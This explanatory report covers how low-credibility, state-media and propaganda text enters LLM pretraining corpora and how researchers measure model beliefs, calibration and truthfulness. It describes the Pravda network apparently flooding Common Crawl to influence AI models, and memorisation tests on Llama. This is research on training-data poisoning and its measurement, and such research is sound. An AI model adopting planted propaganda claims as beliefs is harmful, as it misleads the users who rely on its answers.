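# How fringe web content in pretraining data shapes the truthfulness and beliefs of language models

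## Fringe web text, model beliefs and how both are measured

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It learns to do this from a huge collection of documents, most of them web pages. The collection includes encyclopedias, newspapers and scientific papers, as well as conspiracy sites, miracle-cure shops, propaganda outlets and anonymous message boards. Researchers have asked whether these fringe sources make models less accurate, overconfident, or easier to persuade to abandon a true answer. Fringe text could also be useful, because a model trained without any falsehoods may be worse at recognising them.

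In this report, fringe web text means web pages from sources that often publish false or conspiratorial claims, or from forums with no editorial control. This definition classifies pages by their source, so any given sentence on them may be true or false. Much confusion in the research comes from forgetting this.

### From web crawl to chatbot

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The procedure is the same for a chemistry textbook and a page about chemtrails. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not behave like an assistant until it goes through post-training.

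In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document the whole training sequence and release the data and intermediate models from every stage. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen for code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. Post-training used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Continued pretraining means running next-token training again on an existing model with a chosen set of documents, such as recent news. Experimenters like it because it takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a full run.

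Much of the web text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has kept a free archive of public web pages since 2008. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) traces T5 to Common Crawl through a corpus called C4, GPT-3 through a filtered version of the crawl, and Falcon through a corpus called RefinedWeb. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, has 172 billion tokens, which is small by present standards. Version 1.6 of Dolma, the corpus behind the Olmo models, took 3 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of the crawl, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024).

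*GneissWeb* (2025) lists the steps that turn raw crawl into FineWeb. FineWeb's developers extract the text from each page and drop pages whose addresses are on a blocklist of adult sites. They keep pages that a language classifier scores at 0.65 or higher for English, about 40% of documents according to *FineWeb2* (2025). They then remove repetitive or malformed text and near-duplicates. A stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only pages that another classifier scores as educational, and contains 1.3 trillion tokens.

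None of the steps used to build FineWeb checks claims against evidence. The blocklist targets pornography and the others assess language and form, so a fluent, tidy article against vaccination can get through. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) likewise argue in *Layer of Truth* that filtering in general catches spam and abuse but was not designed to catch plausible sentences that contradict established facts.

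### Five properties that studies run together

Discussions of "misinformation" cover five properties that can easily vary independently: the credibility of a publisher, the truth of a claim, toxicity (abusive or hateful wording), partisanship (a steady lean towards one political side) and state control (whether a government owns or directs the outlet). A polite, unpolitical page can recommend a cancer treatment that doesn't work. A forum post full of insults can report an election result correctly, and a government broadcaster can report football accurately.

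The gap between a site's credibility and the truth of its articles matters most here, and it is wide. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) had professional fact-checkers judge popular news articles soon after publication. The researchers drew one article a day from each of five streams, three of them made up of low-quality sites, so about 93 of the 155 articles came from such sites. For 37 articles, the fact-checkers' most common verdict was "false or misleading". Even if all 37 came from low-quality sites, most of the articles from those sites did not receive that verdict. One reason is that low-quality sites often reprint accurate copy from agencies such as the Associated Press. The articles were also hard to judge, with agreement among the fact-checkers at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is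 perfect agreement.

Reliable outlets also supply material for false stories. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Washington Post headline announcing that vaccinated people now made up a majority of covid deaths. The headline was true, since the great majority of Americans had been vaccinated by then. Twitter users who also shared anti-vaccine articles from unreliable sites shared it disproportionately. In research on Facebook described in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, unflagged posts that encouraged vaccine scepticism had 46 times the impact of posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. Removing every low-credibility site from a training corpus would still leave articles like the Post's in it.

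The source lists that researchers use bring partisanship into the figures. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* uses a list of 570 "low-credibility" sources, and a site qualifies if an earlier study labelled it "extreme Left", "extreme Right", hyperpartisan or satire. *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations* builds its list in the same way and notes that it treats hyperpartisan sites as low-credibility. Anyone who quotes such a figure as the share of false news is also counting satire and strident opinion. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) is more careful and rates reliability and political lean separately.

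*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) is a careful study, but its title makes it easy to misquote. According to its methods section, the labels measure the credibility of the publisher, because nobody has yet checked a post's claim when the platform first recommends it.

### How rating bodies score a site

A low-credibility source is a website that a rating body scores low for factual reporting. Two bodies produce most of the scores used in this field.

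NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to review news sites, scores each site out of 100 on nine pass-or-fail criteria. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* gives 22 points for not publishing false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level and 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly. Correcting errors and separating news from opinion are worth 12.5 points each, and fair headlines are worth 10. The other 25 points are for disclosing owners, advertising, editors and authors.

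The total score can hide whether a site publishes falsehoods. A site that does, and so loses the points for the first two items, but passes everything else scores 60, just enough for the band "Credible with Exceptions". A site that publishes nothing false but never corrects errors, blurs news with opinion and discloses nothing scores 50 and counts as unreliable. Few real sites may fit either description.

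Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website whose ratings appear in hundreds of academic papers, builds its factual score from four parts, each running from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* weights failed fact checks at 40%, sourcing at 25%, transparency at 25% and one-sidedness at 10%. Its own worked example is a site with marks of 4, 6, 7 and 6:

0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.10 × 6 = 5.45, which earns the label "Mixed".

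Only 1.6 of those 5.45 points come from documented falsehoods. Reviewers must read at least ten headlines and five full stories, a small sample of a site with thousands of pages.

The same organisation publishes a separate "credibility" rating that combines several properties into one number. A site earns up to four points for factual reporting, up to three for political neutrality and up to three for traffic and age, and it loses one or two if its country restricts the press. The Bangkok Post drops from 6 to 5, and from high to medium credibility, because of its country's press restrictions. A site with mixed factual reporting, a clear political lean and few readers gets 2 and counts as low credibility. With the same articles but a large audience and ten years of existence, it would get 5. State control can also affect NewsGuard's score, because a government-owned outlet can fail the falsehood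 criterion for quoting its owner's false claims accurately but uncritically.

Researchers then have to choose a cut-off. The Bluesky study classifies a site as low-credibility if its NewsGuard score is 30 or below, while *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* uses a cut-off of 60. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) count a site as misinformation only if Media Bias/Fact Check rates its factual reporting low or very low. The list used in the study of X also includes some sites rated "Mixed". Two papers can therefore report very different amounts of low-credibility text in the same data, even if neither has made a mistake.

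The ratings are still worth using. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86, so the experts broadly agree on how sites rank. They agree much less on the threshold for a bad site. On a common scale, 80% of the sites in one set score below 0.60, against 29% in another. Ratings of individual sites can also differ widely. For example, Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, scores 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from a panel of fact-checkers.

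The lists also contain more right-leaning than left-leaning sources. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* counts 1,231 right-leaning and 527 left-leaning sources with low credibility. The organisation attributes the difference to the number of right-leaning sites that readers submit and to large networks of imitation local news sites. Whatever the cause, removing low-credibility sites from a corpus will also shift its political balance.

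The worst weakness of site ratings for studying language models is their limited coverage. Lin and colleagues' combined list, the largest they knew of, has 11,520 sites, while Common Crawl holds billions of pages. NewsGuard doesn't score platforms where users post without vetting. Site ratings therefore mostly miss anonymous forums, which make up a good part of what people mean by fringe text.

### What it means for a model to believe something

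Researchers use the term "model belief" to mean a stable tendency to treat a claim as true across differently worded questions and different uses. The term does not imply consciousness. The tendency must be stable to exclude flukes, since odd wording can cause a model to give a false answer once.

Churina and colleagues offer a precise version. They take a question with one true and one false answer, say Paris and Marseille for the capital of France, and compute

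ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question).

If the model gives Paris a probability of 0.60 and Marseille 0.03, ΔLL is log 20, or about 3.0. A negative value means the model gives the falsehood a higher probability than the truth. ΔLL can detect changes that a right-or-wrong score misses, since it can fall from 3.0 to 0.2 while the model still answers "Paris". But it compares only two prepared answers, and the model may give a third a higher probability than either.

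Researchers usually test a belief in several ways, because one question is not enough. The simplest test is to ask directly, and the next is to paraphrase the question. Churina and colleagues wrote each fact in the style of news, forums, encyclopedias, academic prose and social media, and in formats from fill-in-the-blank to true-or-false. In one of their cases, a model trained on false text called a hockey puck a "ball" when asked directly, but often gave malformed output when the prompt required a strict format. A harder test is whether the model applies the belief in other tasks, such as whether a model that says a bridge is closed also plans a route around it.

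Internal probes examine the computation inside a model. Churina and colleagues read which answer each successive layer favours. They also copied internal states from a clean model into a corrupted one to test whether this restored the true answer. Probes can mislead because a signal that tracks truth in the test set may actually track how familiar a sentence is.

Measuring a model's beliefs separately from its output lets researchers distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the model believes. A model that has absorbed a false claim about vaccines and repeats it is untruthful but honest. A model that otherwise answers correctly but agrees when a user insists on the false claim is neither truthful nor honest. TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, scores only whether answers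 match the world, so a lower score could reflect a change in the model's beliefs or only in its readiness to express them.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between the probability a model gives an answer and how often such answers are right. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

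ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, conf_b is their average confidence, and acc_b is the share of them that are correct.

If a model gives ten answers, all at 80% confidence, and six are right, there is one bin, so n_b / N is 1 and the ECE is |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.2. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it gives ten more answers at 60% confidence and eight are right, average confidence and accuracy over all twenty are both 70%. The ECE is still 0.2 because the formula uses the absolute gap in each bin, so overconfidence in one bin does not cancel underconfidence in another.

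Ten answers are far too few to judge whether a model is well calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated model would get six or fewer right out of ten at 80% confidence about 12% of the time. A low ECE also doesn't show that a model can tell true statements from false ones. For example, a model that answers "50%" to every item in an evenly split true-or-false quiz has an ECE of zero. Evaluations should report accuracy alongside calibration, since false training text could damage either one.

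### The causal question

A chatbot that repeats a conspiracy theory may have learned it from a fringe site or from a newspaper article that quoted the theory to rebut it. Its answer may also come from post-training, the user's wording or a web page it has just retrieved. The important question is therefore how the same model would differ if the fringe text had been absent from its training data.

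The most direct way to measure the effect of fringe text is to train the model twice from scratch, once with the text and once without, and keep everything else the same. If the fringe text is removed and not replaced, the model also trains on less data, so the experiment measures both changes together. Replacing it with ordinary pages keeps the amount of data equal, but the result then also reflects what was added. The main obstacle is cost. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 56 days on 1,024 processors, or about $2.75 million, and this experiment needs at least two such runs. Researchers therefore use small models, and the results may not carry over to large ones. The FineWeb team trained models on equal samples of 350 billion tokens from rival corpora, which is the right method for choosing a corpus but cannot isolate the effect of fringe text,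 because the corpora differ in many other ways.

Continued pretraining takes less compute than pretraining from scratch, so it is the more practical experiment. Churina and colleagues varied the false share of the added text from 10% to 100% and compared the results with clean controls. This isolates the effect of the added text, but only on a model that had already finished pretraining, and with added text that covered only the test facts. It doesn't show how a small share of false text, scattered among trillions of tokens, affects a model trained on it from the start.

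Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training document were missing, without retraining the model. These estimates need checking, and *Under the Influence* (2026) sets up a controlled evaluation with small models trained on known text. The study first removed duplicates from that text, because assigning credit among copies remains an unsolved problem. This problem is a serious obstacle to research on fringe content, since low-quality sites often reuse one another's stories, and a model trained without one copy would still learn the claim from the others.

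Other designs give only indirect evidence. An audit of a corpus measures what a model could have learned. Comparing a corpus with a model's outputs can show a correlation, but claims that are common on fringe sites are usually common elsewhere too, so the correlation doesn't identify the source. Audits of public chatbots give even weaker evidence about sources because, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide what to reveal about their training data, and even models with downloadable parameters are often released without it. These audits can establish that a chatbot repeats a falsehood, but tracing the falsehood to a page in the pretraining corpus requires a model whose training data outsiders can inspect and, preferably, use to retrain the model without that page.

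## How much low-credibility text training corpora contain

Most counts of low-credibility pages cover open corpora such as C4 and FineWeb. According to Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, a 2023 Washington Post analysis of C4 found text tied to white supremacy, propaganda and conspiracy theories. The measured share of such text depends on what an audit counts and what total it divides by, and audits differ on both.

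### Counting by website

Researchers usually measure low-credibility text in a corpus by matching each page's web address against a list of sites. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) did the groundwork for applying this method to C4, which comes from a single snapshot of Common Crawl taken in April 2019. They ranked its websites by number of tokens. Google's patent archive came first, and the top 25 also included Wikipedia, the New York Times and Al Jazeera. US military sites supplied 34 million of the 156 billion tokens they counted, about 0.02%. The ranking does not include credibility scores.

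*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) used reliability ratings for news sites to examine the training corpus of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The corpus consisted of about 8 million pages linked from the discussion site Reddit. It came without web addresses, so the researchers compared its text with an open imitation that has them, and found at least 2.3 million documents in both. At least 272,000 of those came from news sites of low or mixed reliability. The paper reports this as 12% of the shared documents that have a news rating, but 272,000 is also about 12% of all 2.3 million shared documents, so it is unclear which total the percentage refers to. If only some of the shared documents came from rated news sites, the low- or mixed-reliability share of rated news was higher than 12%.

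The same study found that Reddit users had posted at least 63,000 of the shared documents to forums that Reddit has banned or restricted. This is weaker evidence of bad content, because people on such forums also link to ordinary newspapers.

FineWeb is much bigger and less selective, and news is a small part of it. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) matched its sources with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. Sources rated high for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of tokens in the 2020 release and 0.26% in the 2025 release. A low-credibility source that supplied only 0.1% of tokens in the 2025 release would therefore have more than a third as many tokens as all of these highly rated sources combined.

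The paper also reports that hyperpartisan right-wing content rose from 19.3% to 24.8% over the same period, and hyperpartisan left-wing content from 18.9% to 22.4%. It doesn't state what these are percentages of. They are probably shares of the text from rated outlets. They can hardly be shares of all tokens, since nearly half of FineWeb would then be hyperpartisan.

A different method is to classify the documents themselves. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, drew random samples from three pretraining corpora and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Of about 474,000 documents from Dolma 3, 6.0% were labeled left- or right-leaning, compared with 4.5% for RefinedWeb and 6.2% for the Pile, an older corpus. These are probably underestimates, because when tested on news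 articles labeled by humans, the classifier found only 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones.

The method measures partisanship rather than credibility, but unlike site lists it also covers blogs and forum posts. A classifier for falsehood would be harder to build because it would have to determine whether each claim is true. Random samples also contain few pages from rare sources. If a propaganda network supplied 20 pages in every million, a sample of 474,000 would contain about nine.

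### State media in FineWeb

The most detailed audit concerns news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) started from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control. They had a language model suggest the outlets' web addresses and checked these by hand, which left 1,183. They then extracted every page at those addresses from FineWeb, which covers English from 2013 to 2025, and FineWeb-2, which covers other languages up to mid-2024. After dropping countries and languages with very few pages, they had a dataset, WorldStateMedia, of 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

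The 118 million include many repeats. FineWeb's developers remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so the 79 million English articles come from only 21 million distinct addresses, an average of almost four copies each. The larger count is the right one for an audit of training data, because a model trained on all of FineWeb would train on every copy.

State media made up 0.36% of English pages in 2013, about 0.6% at the peak in early 2017 and 0.19% in mid-2025. Li and colleagues call outlets "controlled" if a government has editorial control over them, as with Russia's RT, and "independent" if they have public funding or ownership but make their own editorial decisions, as with the BBC. Controlled outlets' share of state media rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

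That sounds like a flood of propaganda, but the 93% is a share of a shrinking category. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all English pages that came from controlled outlets:

| Crawl | State media, share of English pages | Controlled share of state media | Controlled outlets, share of English pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2013 | 0.36% | 39% | 0.14% |
| Early 2017 | 0.6% | 64% | 0.39% |
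| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 93% | 0.18% |

Controlled outlets had a slightly larger share in 2025 than in 2013, although their share has fallen by more than half since 2017. Independent public broadcasters changed more, falling from 0.22% of English pages to about 0.01%.

Li and colleagues think controlled pages rose relative to independent pages for different reasons in 2016 and 2024. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In 2024, independent pages fell to a fraction of their former number while controlled pages changed far less, which the researchers attribute to publishers blocking web crawlers.

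The trend also depends on the labels. State Media Monitor revises its classifications every year, but the audit applies the 2025 version to every crawl back to 2013. This matters most for the United States, which has the most English pages in the dataset. In 2025, State Media Monitor reclassified the parent agency of Voice of America from independent to controlled. That agency accounts for 58% of the 15.7 million American pages, and even a Voice of America article from 2014 now counts as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%, though its level is somewhat lower.

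These results don't measure how much of the text is false. Al Jazeera counts as controlled, and the paper's sample articles include an English football story from a Qatari newspaper and a notice about a pop singer's new album from a South African site. The audit also gives its results as a share of all English pages, including shops and recipe sites. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a share of news pages would be more informative, but don't calculate it.

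### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites the American Sunlight Project, a research group, which estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read these sites, and researchers suspect that the intended audience is AI systems.

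*Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined how much of this output Common Crawl had archived. It reports 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The number grew partly because the site publishes a full directory of its pages, which makes it easy for crawlers to copy. The 40,000 pages, collected over many crawls, would be less than 0.002% of the 2.16 billion pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl.

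Before a page can affect a model, the crawler must capture its text, and the model's developers must use that crawl and keep the page when they filter it. DFRLab found that many sites in Glassbridge, a pro-China network, load their articles with a script that Common Crawl's bot doesn't run, so the archive contains the pages without the article text.

DFRLab also tested whether a model had trained on archived propaganda. It gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the first sentence of a known article and let it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word the rest of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. This is strong evidence that the text was in its training data, though perhaps from a copy on another site. The model did not reproduce articles from "Reliable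 Russian News", part of a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023.

The failure to recite the pages is harder to interpret than the success. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or they may have been in the training data anyway, since models can recite only a small part of what they train on, mostly text that occurs many times. The test also didn't examine whether a model that can recite an article treats its claims as true.

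The test couldn't cover the Pravda network because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda pages are newer. DFRLab nevertheless writes that this material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". Its audit is consistent with that prediction but doesn't test it. Chatbots that repeat Pravda claims today may have found them through live web search rather than in training data.

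Searching a corpus by domain can produce misleading counts. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains linked to the Pravda network and found nearly 2 million matches for 2024. He also found 3,783 for 2013, long before the present network's growth, and a third of the matches were in Slovak and another third in Ukrainian. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and established newspapers in Slovakia and Ukraine use the name. By his own analysis, only about 2.68% of the matched pages were hardcore propaganda, so the 2024 total should not be used as a count of Russian disinformation.

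### Small in the corpus, large on one topic

A source with 0.002% of the pages can still supply most of the text on a narrow subject. Let s be the source's share of the corpus, q the share of the source's pages that discuss the topic, and r the share of all other pages that discuss it. The source's share of the pages on that topic is then

topic share = s·q / (s·q + (1 − s)·r).

Suppose a corpus has 2 billion pages and a propaganda network supplies 40,000 of them, or 0.002%. The network devotes 400 of its pages, or 1%, to an invented story about a secret laboratory. Only 200 other pages in the corpus, one in ten million, mention the story. The network supplies 400 of the 600 pages about it, or 67%. If 20,000 other pages discussed the story, the network's share would drop to 2%.

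Topics of the first kind are data voids, where reliable pages are scarce and unreliable ones dominate. A small source is most likely to matter on these topics. The topic share doesn't measure what the other pages say about the story, so 200 rebuttals and 200 repetitions would give the same 67%. To measure that, researchers use the supporting ratio, which is the share of documents that endorse a claim among those that take a side on it. They have calculated it for medical claims, among others.

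A source that supplies a tiny share of a corpus can also supply a large share of the text in one language. Li and colleagues report that state media supply 0.2% of the 636 million Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, or about 1.3 million, but 17.8% of its 166,000 Uyghur pages, or about 29,500. Those Uyghur pages are roughly six in every million of the 5 billion or so pages in the dataset's 114 languages, too few to show up in an audit of the whole corpus.

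| Language | Total pages in FineWeb-2 | State media share | Controlled share of state media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 75% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 60% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 59% |

Belarusian and Nynorsk depend on state media to almost the same degree, but the last column shows that all of Nynorsk's state pages come from independent public broadcasters. For Uyghur, 59% of the state pages come from controlled outlets and the rest from outlets without a label, so documented controlled outlets account for about 10% of all Uyghur pages. The 17.8% state share for Uyghur leaves out everything a model learned about the same subjects in English or Chinese. Models carry over some of what they learn in one language to others, so the figure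 doesn't measure how much of a model's "Uyghur beliefs" comes from governments. A 2026 study by Waight and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite, found Chinese state-coordinated text in multilingual corpora.

Text on a topic can be lopsided even in English, as it is with Crimea. After removing duplicates, Li and colleagues had 215,984 English articles from government-controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. When they grouped the factual statements in these articles by subject, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements on most Crimean subjects. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. The comparison covers only outlets controlled by the two governments, so the Russian share of all English text on Crimea must be far lower. The counts were much closer for articles in Russian and Ukrainian, with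 31,000 from Russian outlets and 17,951 from Ukrainian ones.

### Which sites shut out AI crawlers

The mix of websites open to crawlers is changing too. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may copy. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues collected these files from 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites and looked for rules against 63 AI-related crawlers. Among sites that had a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Misinformation sites were also less likely to have a file, and across all working sites the figures were about 58% and 7%.

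Archived copies of the files show that the share of reputable sites blocking AI crawlers rose from 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler, to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025. The share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. In a separate collection of 3,668 news outlets, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of those with high factual reporting barred OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those with low factual reporting.

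For open corpora, the important rule is the one against Common Crawl's bot. By May 2025, 48.3% of reputable sites and 3.1% of misinformation sites barred it. If all sites had the same number of pages and the bot obeyed every rule, it could still reach 51.7% of reputable pages and 96.9% of misinformation pages. The ratio of misinformation pages to reputable pages would rise by a factor of about 1.9 (0.969 / 0.517), so a corpus with 5 misinformation pages for every 100 reputable ones would end up with about 9 for every 100.

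Crawler blocking by reputable sites would explain the changes in the corpora fairly well. The share of FineWeb from highly factual sources fell by about 40% between 2020 and 2025. In WorldStateMedia, the controlled share of English state media rose from 70% in the last crawl of 2023 to 81% in the next one. Over roughly the same months, the share of reputable sites barring Common Crawl's bot rose from 5% to 33%. This timing doesn't prove that the blocks caused the change, but no other proposed explanation fits as well.

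Still, crawlers can ignore robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2025 which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. But in July 2024, 26 reputable news sites changed their rules to ban the crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company, after reports that it had ignored such files.

Some sites have their servers refuse crawlers instead of relying on robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore. The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is much less clear for this kind of blocking. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused them. Under an older Anthropic crawler name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The robots.txt figures therefore probably overstate how open misinformation sites are, at least to some crawlers.

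Older copies also reduce the effect. FineWeb includes crawls going back to 2013, and a new rule doesn't remove what Common Crawl has already archived. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that now bar Common Crawl's bot. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes an investigation by The Atlantic that found the archive also holds millions of articles that publishers meant to sell, from newspapers and magazines such as the New York Times and The Economist. Many such sites send the full text and then hide it from non-subscribers with a script, which the bot doesn't run. Common Crawl denies going behind paywalls or using any method to evade restrictions. The dispute seems to be mainly about whether copying text before a site hides it counts as getting past the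 paywall.

Licensing deals may close more of the gap, but only for companies that can pay. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and Bild among the papers that admit OpenAI's crawlers and block other crawlers because of such agreements. Audits of public corpora don't cover text obtained this way, so OpenAI's training data may contain more reputable news than FineWeb does. The loss of reputable news would most affect developers who depend on new Common Crawl releases and have no licences.

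## When next-word prediction favours true statements: theory and small models

Corpus audits count pages, and pretraining turns such counts into probabilities without checking whether the statements are true. If a model still favours true statements, the reason must be patterns in the text or differences in how easily models learn them.

### Calibration to the corpus and to the world

Each token of training text adds −log p to the loss, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss.

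Suppose 100 documents reach the same fork in a sentence about a disputed claim. Thirty go on to endorse the claim, which is false, and 70 reject it. If the model gives the endorsement a probability of a, its average loss at the fork is

loss(a) = −0.30 log a − 0.70 log(1 − a).

The loss is lowest at a = 0.30, where it is 0.61 with natural logarithms. A model that gave the falsehood a probability of 0.01 would be closer to the truth, but its loss would be 1.39, and further training would push the probability up towards 0.30.

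*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point in general form. It considers all the statements to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If the model's total probability for those statements differs from their total share of the training distribution, scaling their probabilities up or down together would lower the loss, so training is not finished. The argument applies to any model flexible enough to make this adjustment. It also fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less so after reinforcement learning.

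Calibration to the corpus differs from calibration to the world. If ten false claims each have a supporting ratio of 0.30, a model calibrated to the corpus gives each a 0.30 probability of being true. It correctly judges all ten false, but with only 70% confidence, so it is underconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.3. If the supporting ratio were 0.70, the model would wrongly judge all ten true with 70% confidence, for an error of 0.7. Good calibration on exam questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on topics where most of the text is wrong.

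How a program picks words from these probabilities also matters. The model that gives the falsehood a probability of 0.30 repeats it about three times in ten if the program samples at random, but never if the program always takes the most probable continuation.

In real corpora, however, a rebuttal seldom starts with the same words as an endorsement, and a page that repeats a claim ten times affects the loss more than a page that mentions it once. Measured supporting ratios are therefore only a rough guide to a model's probabilities.

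### How context changes the prediction

The figure of 0.30 is an average over very different pages. Suppose 32 of the 100 documents come from conspiracy forums, and 28 of those endorse the claim. Of the other 68, only two do. A model that can recognise a forum page assigns the false continuation a probability of 28/32, or 0.875, on forum pages and 2/68, or 0.03, elsewhere. Its average loss drops from 0.61 to 0.21, so training strongly rewards the model for learning cues to the kind of page.

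Both predictions match the corpus. A base model may therefore have no single answer to whether the moon landings were faked, because its prediction depends on the kind of document the question seems to appear in.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a direct use of such cues, in which researchers put each page's web address before its text during pretraining. This improved models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. The researchers could then steer a model by putting a suitable address, real or invented, before a prompt. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the addresses help mainly by grouping pages from the same source.

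Models also respond to named sources when the conflicting claims are in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models with invented sources and found that the models favoured claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference.

### Imitative falsehoods and TruthfulQA

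If models match their corpus, they should reproduce popular errors. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls these errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that have a high likelihood under the training text. A model that learned its corpus better would produce more imitative falsehoods, even though it would make fewer multiplication errors.

Their benchmark has 817 questions across 38 categories, including one about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The researchers wrote questions that some people get wrong and dropped those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. A human participant with internet access answered 94% of a sample of 250 truthfully.

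Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the true but useless answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

The scoring explains part of this trend, because "No comment" counts as truthful and small models gave more uninformative answers. But larger models also did worse than small ones on a multiple-choice version, where they could not give uninformative answers. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, so the structure was not the problem. Choosing questions that GPT-3 got wrong may have exaggerated its error rate, but not that of GPT-Neo/J, which the researchers did not use to select questions.

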